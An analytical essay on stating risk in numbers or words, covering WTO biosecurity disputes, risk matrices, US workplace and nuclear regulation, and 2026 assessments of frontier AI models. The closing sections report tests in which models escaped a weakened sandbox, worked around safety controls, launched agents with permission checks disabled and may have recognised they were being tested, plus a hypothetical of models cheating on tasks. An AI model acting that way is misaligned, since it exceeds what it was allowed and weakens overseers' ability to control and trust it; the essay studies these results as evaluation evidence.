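Australia said its assessors had relied on expert judgement where evidence was limited or the biology varied naturally. It argued that a tribunal should accept such a judgement if it fell within a range that scientists would consider legitimate. The Appellate Body disagreed, because that test applies to scientific evidence and not to what an assessor concludes from it. Expert judgement is part of the assessor's reasoning, so it has to meet the stricter test from the second hormones dispute, which requires the reasoning to be objective and coherent.

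Australia also wanted the stricter test to apply only to the final conclusion. But the assessors had calculated their conclusion from the steps and given no separate argument for it, so a panel that could not examine the steps would have had almost nothing to review. The Appellate Body added that the right approach depends on how an assessment is built, so a tribunal may not need to review every assessment step by step.

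Assessors may still use expert judgement when the evidence is incomplete, but they must document it, explain how they reached it and base it on the available evidence. Marking where they used judgement is not enough, though Australia thought it was. The panel had found long discussions of the evidence followed by a number, with little explanation of how the assessors got from one to the other. In several places, the assessors had used their judgement even though scientific evidence was available.

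The testimony of Dr Deckers, one of the panel's fire blight experts, shows how easily a judgement can change when it is turned into a number. He wrote that the chance of bacteria passing from an imported apple to a plant at the right moment was "rather small". Later he said that the assessors' range of zero to one in a million was "very low" and therefore "true". In the assessors' vocabulary, "very low" starts at one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the top of the range he endorsed. His answer does not show whether he had considered what the range would imply for millions of apples.

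The Appellate Body also remarked that Australia's choice of a semi-quantitative method suggested "a degree of confidence in the available scientific evidence". This inference is weak, because people often give a range when the evidence is poor, and these assessors chose uniform distributions for that reason. The remark supported the sounder point that Australia must have thought the evidence sufficient for a full risk assessment, since it carried one out instead of acting provisionally under Article 5.7. That point would still hold if the assessment had used only words.

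### Did the numbers cost Australia the case?

One way to read the case is that the numbers exposed a weak assessment. The panel could see that the assessors had chosen a range covering fairly frequent events for something they thought would almost certainly not happen. New Zealand could recalculate the result with a different range and show how much it changed. Neither criticism would have been possible if the assessors had simply called the chance "negligible".

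Exposing the flaws in a numerical method also depends on critics being free to point them out. In *Comments by the Government of New Zealand*, a response to a draft of the study, officials wrote that they had left out detailed criticism of the semi-quantitative method at Biosecurity Australia's explicit request. At the WTO, however, New Zealand alleged three fundamental flaws in the method, according to Third World Network: the inflated maximum for "negligible", the uniform distribution and an overestimate of the volume of trade.

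Australia would probably have lost even without the numbers. The panel found too little evidence for the assessors' estimates at four of the eight importation steps, including their assumption that the bacteria would always be present in the orchards supplying the apples, which would have been just as weak in words. The panel also rejected the analysis of consequences, which was verbal from the start. Two of its experts had called the consequences of fire blight "high", as Australia had, but the panel was reviewing Australia's reasoning, not the rating itself.

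The opposite reading, that the ruling penalises assessors who quantify, has some merit. Tribunals accept assessments without numbers, and an assessor who gives no range for "negligible" cannot give the wrong one. Australia's assessors gave a range, which became a separate ground for ruling against them. A government lawyer might reasonably advise the next team to use only words.

The next team of assessors kept the six words and their definitions but dropped the probabilities in Biosecurity Australia's *Draft report for the non-regulated analysis of existing policy for apples* (2011). They now concluded that New Zealand's standard commercial practices already kept the risk from the three disputed pests within Australia's limit. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Attachment A* (2011) summarises the final version, which allowed imports from registered orchards, subject to disease monitoring,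 washing and inspection.

Biosecurity Australia may have dropped the numbers because of the ruling, or it may simply have gone back to the verbal methods it had used in earlier assessments. The agency based its new conclusion on New Zealand's growing and packing practices and on new research, not on the change of method.

The verbal method used in 2011 still contained much the same arithmetic, but in a cruder form that gave critics less to check. To combine the likelihoods of successive steps, the assessors used a table of rules in which, for example, "low" and "moderate" make "low", and two "very low" likelihoods make "extremely low". For all 21 combinations in the table, multiplying the midpoints of the 2006 ranges leads to the same word as the table does. But the rules round off the result after every step. If one step is "low" and the next three are "moderate", the rules give an overall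 likelihood of "low", while multiplying the midpoints gives about 2%, which is in the 2006 range for "very low".

### How a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order

Both assessments combined likelihood and consequences in a risk matrix. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Excerpts from final inventory of issues from New Zealand apple IRA* records a complaint that the matrices in an earlier draft created errors by cutting continuous quantities into steps. The risk analyst Tony Cox developed this criticism in a 2008 article, "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" According to a summary by Julian Talbot (2018), a writer on risk management, Cox argues that matrices can correctly compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards. They can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

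*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples. Suppose one ounce of fuel spills five times an hour at one site, and 10 pounds leak once a week at another. Under a US military standard, both events would arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The small spills would be rated negligible in severity and "medium" overall, while the large leak would be rated "high" overall. But the small spills add up to 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, which is more than five times as much fuel as the large leak.

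The same mistake could occur in Australia's matrix at the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. In an example with invented figures, "moderate" consequences are losses between $100 million and $300 million. A pest with a 4% chance of causing $250 million in damage would have an expected loss of $10 million, but under the matrix Australia would rate the risk "very low" and take no precautions. A pest with a 6% chance of causing $100 million in damage would have an expected loss of only $6 million, but Australia would rate the risk "low" and restrict the fruit.

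The 2006 study contains a real example of very different estimates receiving the same rating. The assessors had one estimate that 4.1% of apples would carry the apple leafcurling midge, a small fly, and another that 0.13% would, a difference of about 30 times. The higher estimate made the likelihood of an invasion "high" and the lower one made it "moderate", but the matrix rated the overall risk "low" for both.

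Matrices do worst when severe events are rare and common events are mild. Ranking risks at random can then be more accurate than using the matrix, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its walkthrough of Cox's proof. Cox, quoted by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, accepts that matrices can be "very useful" when likelihood and severity rise together, but he thinks the opposite pattern may be common. Australia's two pests fit this pattern. Fire blight was unlikely and serious, the midge was likely and mild, and the matrix rated both "low".

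People who defend matrices tend to blame the way others use them. Julian Talbot concedes that matrices have many limitations and warns that they can mislead when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. A review in the oil-industry magazine JPT, which examined 30 papers recommending matrices as best practice, found several flaws but suggested that some could be corrected. Biosecurity Australia defends its fixed vocabulary on more practical grounds, saying that standard words guide analysts and make assessments more consistent.

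Better training would not prevent the error in the fuel example, where a competent and honest user still ranks the risks in the wrong order. But the example supplies exact quantities, and anyone who has those can multiply them without a matrix. A matrix is easier to defend where nobody has such figures. The fire blight assessors had calculated a probability but had no figure for the consequences. They turned the probability back into a word so that they could look it up in the matrix.

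The matrix also put a number on Australia's limit, which the government had stated only as a "very low" risk. For a disease with "high" consequences, the matrix allowed a likelihood of at most 0.1% a year. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Apples from New Zealand* records an appeal by Australian apple growers against this kind of precision. They claimed that the assessors had redefined the country's acceptable level of risk by assigning numbers and by counting only one year of trade. The appeal panel disallowed the claim because the official handbook did not prescribe a method, and the panel had no authority to consider whether the method was good.

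## Must the acceptable level of risk be a number?

The Australian apple growers believed that assessors had taken over a decision that belonged to the government. Estimating a risk and deciding how much of it to accept are different jobs, and either can be done in numbers or words. A government might compare an estimated 3% chance that a disease will arrive with a limit of "very low", or compare an estimate of "unlikely" with a limit of 1%. In both cases, someone has to translate the word into a number to tell whether the risk is acceptable.

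Kazuhito Yamashita's article for the Canon Institute for Global Studies, *Did Tokyo lose to Seoul in the WTO's ruling* (2019), describes a graph of risk, measured as one death per so many people, against intake of a harmful substance. Scientists work out the line that connects the two. The government picks a level of risk, perhaps one death per 10,000 people or one per 100 million, and uses the line to find how much of the substance to allow. It needs scientific evidence for the line, but not for the level it picks.

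The SPS Agreement calls the level of risk a country chooses to accept its "appropriate level of protection". The WTO's Appellate Body restated in *Korea* (2019) that a country doesn't have to express this level as a number, but that the level must not be so vague that nobody can apply the treaty's other rules to it.

Fairly loose wording can pass this test. In *Are Korea's Import Bans on Japanese Foods Based on Scientific Principles?* (2019), Hamada and Ishikawa cite a panel that placed the United States' acceptable level of risk for foot-and-mouth disease "somewhere between low and zero risk". They also cite WTO committee guidance that recommends numbers where feasible, because numbers make it easier to see whether a country is treating similar dangers differently.

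Vagueness causes the most trouble under Article 5.6, the rule against needlessly strict measures. The complaining country has to propose an alternative that is practical, restricts trade significantly less and still achieves the chosen level. If the level is unclear, no one can show that the alternative achieves it. The outcome of a dispute between Japan and South Korea depended on this problem.

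### Fish from Fukushima

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Korea required extra tests of Japanese food for radioactive substances. In 2012 it banned pollock from one Japanese prefecture and cod from five. In 2013 it expanded the testing and banned 28 kinds of fishery products from eight prefectures. Japan challenged the restrictions at the WTO in 2015, arguing mainly that they discriminated against Japanese food and went further than Korea's own level of protection required. It didn't claim that Korea lacked a proper risk assessment.

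Korea described that level in three parts. It wanted radioactivity in food to stay at the levels found in an ordinary environment, without a major nuclear accident. It wanted exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard principle of radiation protection. It also wanted the dose from food to stay below 1 millisievert (mSv) a year. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for harm to the body.

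The third part is a numerical limit on dose, not on risk. Radiation experts commonly assume that 1,000 mSv adds about a 5% chance of fatal cancer and that the added risk is proportional to the dose, however small. On that assumption, 1 mSv adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000, so Korea's limit accepted some risk, although Korea never stated the limit as a risk.

Japan proposed that Korea test Japanese food only for caesium and reject anything above 100 becquerels per kilogram (Bq/kg), a measure of the radioactivity in the food itself. This limit was ten times as strict as the international guideline, and Korea already applied it to food in general. Caesium would stand in for strontium, plutonium and other radioactive substances. The panel's experts agreed that Japan's data supported this, since food below the caesium limit contained the other substances at levels below their own international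 limits.

The panel then compared the resulting dose with Korea's limit. Japan had calculated a maximum of 0.8 mSv a year, or 0.94 mSv in the worst case. The panel concluded that the dose would stay below 1 mSv even if Koreans ate nothing but Japanese food. Before the accident, Japanese products had made up only 0.37% of the Korean food market. If the worst-case figure describes an entirely Japanese diet, the average Korean would receive about 0.0035 mSv a year at that market share.

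In 2018 the panel ruled mostly for Japan. It accepted that the caesium test would not have been good enough when Korea introduced its first measures. The data from 2011 were too limited, and in 2012 Japan itself considered the banned cod and pollock unsafe to sell. But by 2013 the evidence was much stronger, and the panel found that the test would achieve Korea's level of protection for almost all the products.

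The Appellate Body reversed this ruling in April 2019. The panel had accepted all three parts of Korea's description, but had then asked only whether the dose would be below 1 mSv. According to the WTO report, the panel should have either tested Japan's proposal against all three parts or explained why some of them didn't belong to Korea's level of protection. It did neither, and in effect treated the 1 mSv limit as the whole standard.

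This is logically sound. A driver who must go as slowly as is practical, and never above 30, may still be breaking the rule at 29. The panel found that the dose would probably be "significantly lower" than 1 mSv, but it never asked whether Korea could reasonably achieve an even lower dose.

Korea's description could be read in two ways. Korea had said that it adopted the 1 mSv limit to quantify the highest exposure it would accept, "keeping in mind" its other two aims. This could mean that the number already took full account of those aims, in which case Japan had proved its point. One of the panel's experts gave this reading some support by describing 1 mSv as a minor addition to the doses people already receive. But the number could also be a ceiling, with the other two aims requiring Korea to keep exposure lower where it could. The panel leaned towards the first reading without clearly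 adopting it, and the Appellate Body did not choose between them.

### Can anyone test "as low as reasonably achievable"?

Japan argued that "as low as reasonably achievable" could not be a level of protection because it did not define any particular level. The panel had supporting evidence from the international body that sets radiation standards, which called the principle "a process rather than an endpoint", and from an expert who said it had "no easily discernible end point". The panel also noted that Korea had provided no evidence of adopting this three-part level before the dispute began.

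Tsuyoshi Kawase, a legal scholar quoted in the Canon Institute for Global Studies article, thinks the Appellate Body probably wanted the panel to rule explicitly that Korea's two verbal aims added nothing to the 1 mSv limit. Yamashita doubts that Korea could base a risk assessment on such a vague level. The Appellate Body acknowledged that the evidence might have called the verbal aims into question, but said the panel had made no finding on this.

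*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), however, describes an arrangement similar to Korea's in the British and American nuclear industries, among others. Regulators reject any risk above an upper limit. Below that limit, companies must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. This gives Korea's wording a meaning that outsiders can test, at least roughly, by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents.

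A panel applying this test to Korea's ban would have asked what the ban achieved beyond the caesium test, and at what cost. The answer might well have favoured Japan, since the extra reduction in dose appears to have been tiny. But the panel would also have had to decide whose costs count, because much of the cost fell on Japanese fishing communities. Korea's description did not settle this, and that omission is a better reason to call the standard vague than the lack of a number.

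The reversal did not make the ban lawful. *Fishy SPS Measures?* (Brewster and Fischer 2021) describes Korea's victory as procedural. The Appellate Body could not make its own findings of fact, so it could not correct the panel's mistake, and the paper warns that a defending country can win simply because a panel made an error. Korea still had its measures in place when the international law blog EJIL: Talk! later compared the case with a Chinese import ban.

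Japan might have done better with other arguments. According to the Canon Institute for Global Studies article, all eight claims under Article 5.1, the duty to base restrictions on a risk assessment, had succeeded in appeals up to 2008, but only one of three claims under Article 5.6 had. Japan could also have argued under Article 5.5 that Korea was inconsistent, because its complete ban implied that it accepted no risk from Japanese fish, while it allowed up to 100 Bq/kg of caesium in other food.

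### "Significant risk" in American workplaces

American regulators have faced the same question. One started with a standard in words and ended up with a number, although the Supreme Court had said it didn't need a number.

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1 because benzene causes leukaemia. OSHA's policy was to assume that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe and to set the limit as low as was feasible for industry. It therefore saw no need to estimate how many workers the old limit was harming.

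The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that a workplace is not unsafe merely because it carries some risk. Before OSHA could tighten a limit, it had to find that the existing exposure posed a "significant" risk and that the new limit would reduce it. The Appellate Body later refused to read a similar minimum magnitude of risk into the SPS Agreement.

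Stevens added that this requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm, and it could rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant.

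The two examples differ by a factor of a million, but the first is the risk from one drink and the second is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years takes the first risk about 128,000 times, which adds up to about a 1-in-8,000 chance of death. That lifetime risk is much closer to the second example.

OSHA nevertheless came to use a risk of one in a thousand over a 45-year working life as its guide to what is significant. In 1987 it issued the 1 part per million limit again, this time with estimates. It calculated that a working life of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that the new limit would reduce this to about 10. The remaining risk was ten times the level OSHA considered significant, but OSHA did not think industry could feasibly go lower. It therefore used the number to decide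 when to act, but not to decide when a workplace was safe enough.

Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty. If nobody can estimate a risk, a regulator who must first show that it is significant may have to leave people exposed to it. Stevens's allowance for cautious assumptions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because OSHA still needs some evidence to apply the assumptions to. Justice Rehnquist, who cast the fifth vote against the limit, objected instead that Congress had left OSHA to decide how much safety was worth paying for, a choice he thought elected legislators should have made themselves.

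### The nuclear safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, chose its numbers openly. It began work on safety goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, drawing on methods from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. In 1986 it adopted a policy statement that sets two goals in words and gives each a numerical benchmark.

| Goal in words | Benchmark | Approximate yearly risk per person |
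|---|---|---|
| People near a plant bear no significant additional risk to life and health | The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident is at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents | 5 in 10 million |
| The risk to society is no greater than from competing ways of generating electricity, and adds little to other risks | The risk of fatal cancer from the plant is at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes | 2 in a million |

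The last column follows from simple arithmetic. Roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million. The first benchmark applies to people within a mile of the plant and the second to those within 10 miles. A 1983 version of the second used 50 miles, which would have made the average risk look smaller because most people 50 miles away are at much lower risk than those nearby.

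The NRC stated its goals in words and explained that its numerical benchmarks were for judging whether a plant meets them. Korea also had a verbal standard and a numerical one, but never explained how they were connected. If it had said whether a dose below 1 mSv counted as reasonably low, the panel would have known what to test.

As Koessler and colleagues note, the NRC uses its safety goals to help judge whether to impose new requirements on existing plants. The goals are not binding limits. The law requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which Congress did not define with a number. A plant can have an estimated risk above a benchmark without breaking the law, and it must still follow every regulation if its estimate is lower. The NRC considered estimates of accident risk too uncertain to determine compliance on their own.

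To avoid estimating deaths every time, NRC staff commonly use the chance of serious damage to the reactor core as a stand-in, with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. Engineers can estimate this chance from the design and condition of the plant, without predicting the weather on the day of the accident or how quickly people would evacuate. It is still an estimate of probability, but it involves fewer steps. The stand-in works only as long as the relationship between core damage and deaths holds, so it may need adjusting for a very different reactor.

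### Risk thresholds for AI

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues proposed something similar for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, but had not said how likely or how severe a harm they were willing to accept. Koessler and colleagues argued that a risk threshold would be more principled, because it limits the harm itself. A capability threshold may be too strict if few people would misuse the capability or if defences are good, and too lax if many would and the defences are poor.

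A company can use a risk threshold directly by estimating the risk from an AI model and releasing the model only if the estimate is below the threshold. It can also use the risk threshold indirectly, by using a risk model to find the capability at which the risk would cross it and making that the capability threshold. Evaluators then need only test whether a new AI model has that capability.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company will not raise the yearly chance of a certain biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000. It believes that 10 groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of success. A model that doubled each group's chance would add about 10 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10,000, which is the limit. The company would therefore set its capability threshold just below a doubling of each group's chance of success, and look for a test that can detect when a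 model reaches it.

The example also shows the weakness of the indirect method. If 50 groups are trying instead of 10, a model at the threshold would add five times the acceptable risk, and no capability test would reveal the mistake. Setting the threshold in advance still requires an unreliable estimate, but at an earlier stage, so people may later forget that the threshold depends on it.

There are still good reasons to make the estimate early. A company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes this harder. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company compare cyberattacks with biological weapons and avoid spending heavily on the smaller danger. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone could make this possible. They also expect limits to leave companies free to find cheaper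 or better safeguards, because companies can choose how to stay below a limit on harm.

The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. Severe AI incidents have been rare, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A limit may make the estimates less reliable by giving companies a reason to keep them low, which the uncertainty makes easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. Companies can similarly avoid crossing a capability threshold by testing their models half-heartedly, but another evaluator can repeat a capability test much more easily than a forecast of terrorism.

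For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. They thought risk thresholds could also inform release decisions directly, for example by requiring a company to notify its board or a regulator if a risk estimate exceeded the threshold. Until estimates improve, a risk threshold should not by itself determine either the capability thresholds or the release decision.

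Japan could propose a limit on caesium instead of dose because scientists had measured how caesium related to other radioactive substances and could calculate the dose from a given diet. Similarly, an AI company that relies on a benchmark score needs better evidence of how scores relate to successful attacks. Without it, the company can measure the score precisely and still not know how much risk it is accepting.

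### Choosing the number

Even with perfect estimates, someone would have to choose the limit, and limits in other industries vary widely. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for certain fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators are an exception. They worked out how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks and applied the same ratio to shipping. This would be hard to do for AI, because company revenue is a poor measure of benefits such as scientific discoveries.

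A limit must also specify which dangers and what period it covers. American regulators once limited rocket launches to 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three together. The total is about the same, but a launch with little toxic gas can carry more risk from debris. For AI, a limit on the harm in the next 12 months would fit a company's planning, but could leave out the harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

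The hardest choice may be what to compare the model with. It seems reasonable to count only the risk that a new model adds to what already exists, but if that includes rival companies' models, each company can argue that its own adds little because criminals could use a competitor's. All of them could then stay within their limits while the total risk kept rising. A regulator could prevent this by setting a limit for the whole industry, though it would have to divide that limit among the companies. This is one reason to agree with Koessler and colleagues that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits, much as Rehnquist thought that Congress should have decided how safe a workplace must be.

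No well-known AI developer or regulator appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the probability of severe harm since then. The figures in AI laws mostly define how much harm counts as catastrophic, not how likely that harm is allowed to be, and the EU's code leaves developers to define their own risk tiers.

Some companies have set numerical limits on test scores rather than on risk itself. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, the AI company xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous questions it was supposed to refuse. The company called this a criterion for accepting risk, but a model that answered 1 in 25 would pass whether its answers were useless to terrorists or gave them the one step they were missing.

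## What do assessments of dangerous AI capabilities report now?

In September 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 with a report of more than 200 pages on the model's abilities and safety. The report, *System Card* (2026), contains a large number of test scores, many with margins of error, but states its conclusion about chemical and biological weapons in words. Anthropic considered the risk of catastrophe "low, but still not negligible" with its safeguards in place.

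Other recent assessments follow the same pattern. Developers use numbers for what a model can do and words for how dangerous it is.

### From threat scenario to verdict

An assessment starts with a threat scenario, which describes how a model could contribute to severe harm. Developers and outside specialists might imagine a novice who uses a model to make a known virus, and ask what stops novices from doing this today. If the main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill, a model's knowledge of biology matters less than its ability to guide a novice through an experiment. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of common practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such an obstacle a "bottleneck".

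Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each have a safety framework, a policy for how the company will test its models and respond to the results. Each company sets capability thresholds in its framework. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

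Assessors run automated tests first because they are quick. If a new model scores below an older one that the company already considers safe, they may stop there. Otherwise they test whether the model removes a bottleneck in the threat scenario, and experts probe it in longer sessions. The most demanding method is an uplift trial, which simulates a large part of the scenario and has novices attempt the steps with and without the model. Companies mix these methods, and Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that are no more capable than its best existing ones.

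In its written verdict, the company decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and then whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Anthropic does this for each new model in a system card, and every few months it also publishes a risk report covering all its models.

### A biological assessment

For most of its automated tests on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had chosen a result that it would regard as notable.

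| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on obtaining a virus | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens |
| Predicting how RNA sequences behave | Above the 90th percentile of human participants | Above the 75th percentile |
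| Designing new RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | Above the 75th percentile |

The 57 human participants in the RNA tests came from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. The model fell short only on the DNA screening test, which Anthropic plans to drop because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

Small differences between scores mean little. After Anthropic updated its version of the image test, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and another model, Opus 5, scored 0.55. On the old version, Opus 5 had led 0.59 to 0.56.

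Experts also developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant that it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant that it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a 3 on the scale, while a third gave it 0. The average of those three ratings is 2, which none of the chemists chose. No expert gave the model a 4.

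Anthropic based its verdict on CB-2 on these human judgements. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace a leading specialist because the model had few original ideas, went along with weak plans and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Some of the model's figures for yields and doses turned out to be guesses. MCNAIR reviewed the decision on the web forum LessWrong and also noted how much it depended on evaluations by people. That reliance seems appropriate, since a list of the model's typical mistakes is better evidence about whether it can replace a specialist than a score of 0.58 on virology questions.

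Anthropic treated uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. It found it hard to say whether the model had reached CB-1, so it assumed the model had. It was also uncertain about CB-2, but decided the model had not reached that threshold. In June, Anthropic had also decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, calling this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company gave both models stricter biological safeguards anyway, so the classification mattered less than one might expect.

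The final conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe is low but not negligible, covers both severity and likelihood. But a reader can't tell whether "low" means one chance in 50 or one in 50,000, or over what period.

### A cyber assessment

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra also mixes numbers and words. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two hacking benchmarks. The threshold and the verdict are both stated in words. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", meaning that it had failed to show that the model was below the threshold. By the release in September, it had concluded that Astra "meets our Critical threshold", meaning that it had evidence the model was above it. Either statement could justify the same precautions, which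 at first included limiting Astra to defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws.

Anthropic reached a different verdict on a model with a similar score. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's blog review of the system card that Anthropic published in November, reports that Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 problems in ExploitGym (39.2%), about three percentage points below Astra. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's upper cyber threshold, which requires a model to carry out whole operations on its own, develop new methods of attack and adapt to stay inside a target's systems.

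Both verdicts could be right, because the companies define their thresholds differently, they may have given their models different tools, and both considered other evidence as well. But nobody could tell from the verdicts or the scores which model is more dangerous. Some ExploitGym problems have no solution, so Mythos 5.2's score of 39.2% understates the share of solvable problems it solved. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer detect an improvement.

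A higher score can even come with a lower risk. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in another Anthropic test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, about 150 more than Opus 5.5, which rediscovered 81.3%. Criminals could use this ability to break into computers, but Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser, and says that each round left fewer to find. The effect on risk depends on whether defenders search before criminals do and how quickly they install the repairs, neither of which the test measures.

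### What an uplift trial would add

Uplift trials compare people working with and without a model, so they are more informative than a test of the model alone. Anthropic lists them among its methods, but the human exercises it describes for Mythos 5.1 have no group working without the model. The most detailed of these was a planning exercise run with the firm Frontier Design Group.

Five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus, a defensive task that called for skills similar to those needed to develop a weapon. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The aim was to see whether the generalists could match the specialists when everyone had the model.

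The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably distinguish their plans from the generalists' plans. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although specialists still had a modest advantage in spotting technical details.

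Five teams are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, luck alone would produce that result one time in ten. The exercise also can't show how much the model helped, because nobody knows how far apart the teams would have been without it. The participants' own view is useful, but it is a guess about something they had not tried.

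The exercise for Mythos 5.2 was larger, with two tasks and 16 participants reporting on each, but it again relied on estimates of how long the work would take without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours of work, which the participants did in 16 hours. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model may have saved a lot of time without producing a workable plan.

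A controlled trial would avoid some of these problems. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory task with a model and 100 attempt it with only the internet, and 20 succeed in the first group and 10 in the second. The model appears to double the success rate. But with groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 20 percentage points, so the model might have made almost no difference or tripled the rate.

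The 20% is the success rate of volunteers on one task, in a laboratory that someone else has equipped. Even a precise result from such a trial would not be a probability of harm, because an attacker would also have to obtain the materials, avoid the police and complete every other step. If nearly everyone fails at one of those steps, doubling the success rate on an easier one does little to raise the chance that an attack succeeds. The trial also doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack.

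### How often models misbehave in tests

Some tests measure how often a model does something it shouldn't, and these rates are especially easy to mistake for risks. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The models could not complete most of the tasks without escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

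Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic misbehaviour "low" for all three models, although the rate of rule-breaking in the test fell by more than 90%. The unchanged rating may be right. The test measures what a model does when breaking the rules is easy and following them means failure. The risk also depends on how often real work creates that situation, whether anyone notices in time and how much damage the model could do.

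When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the model worked around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. This is less than a two-thousandth of the rate in the sandbox test. The two figures count different kinds of behaviour, and monitors can miss things, but the gap shows how poorly a test that tempts a model to misbehave predicts the rate in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion that it was in a test, so its rate may have been low because it recognised the test.

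Even a large difference between two models' rates doesn't show which model will do more harm. Suppose, to invent some figures, that one model cheats in 1% of test runs and another in 60%. The second is less trustworthy on those tasks. But if people gave the first model a million similar tasks and the second 10,000, the first would cheat about 10,000 times and the second about 6,000. Most of those cases might be harmless shortcuts, but a single one in a power station's control system could cause a disaster.

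### What "low" means in a risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains the company's verdict on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The argument has eight main claims, some of which rest on narrower ones. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects most of their behaviour. It gives four reasons, including its experience with earlier models, which makes such misalignment "unlikely", and the way it trained the current ones, which makes it "somewhat unlikely".

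None of the four reasons is as strong as the conclusion. Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each of four pieces of evidence would by itself reduce the chance to 25%. If the four are independent, together they reduce it to about 1.2%. If all four depend on the same tests and the model has learned to recognise those tests, the chance stays near 25%. Anthropic lists undetected awareness of testing as a limitation of its argument, but verbal ratings make it hard to tell how much this would weaken the argument.

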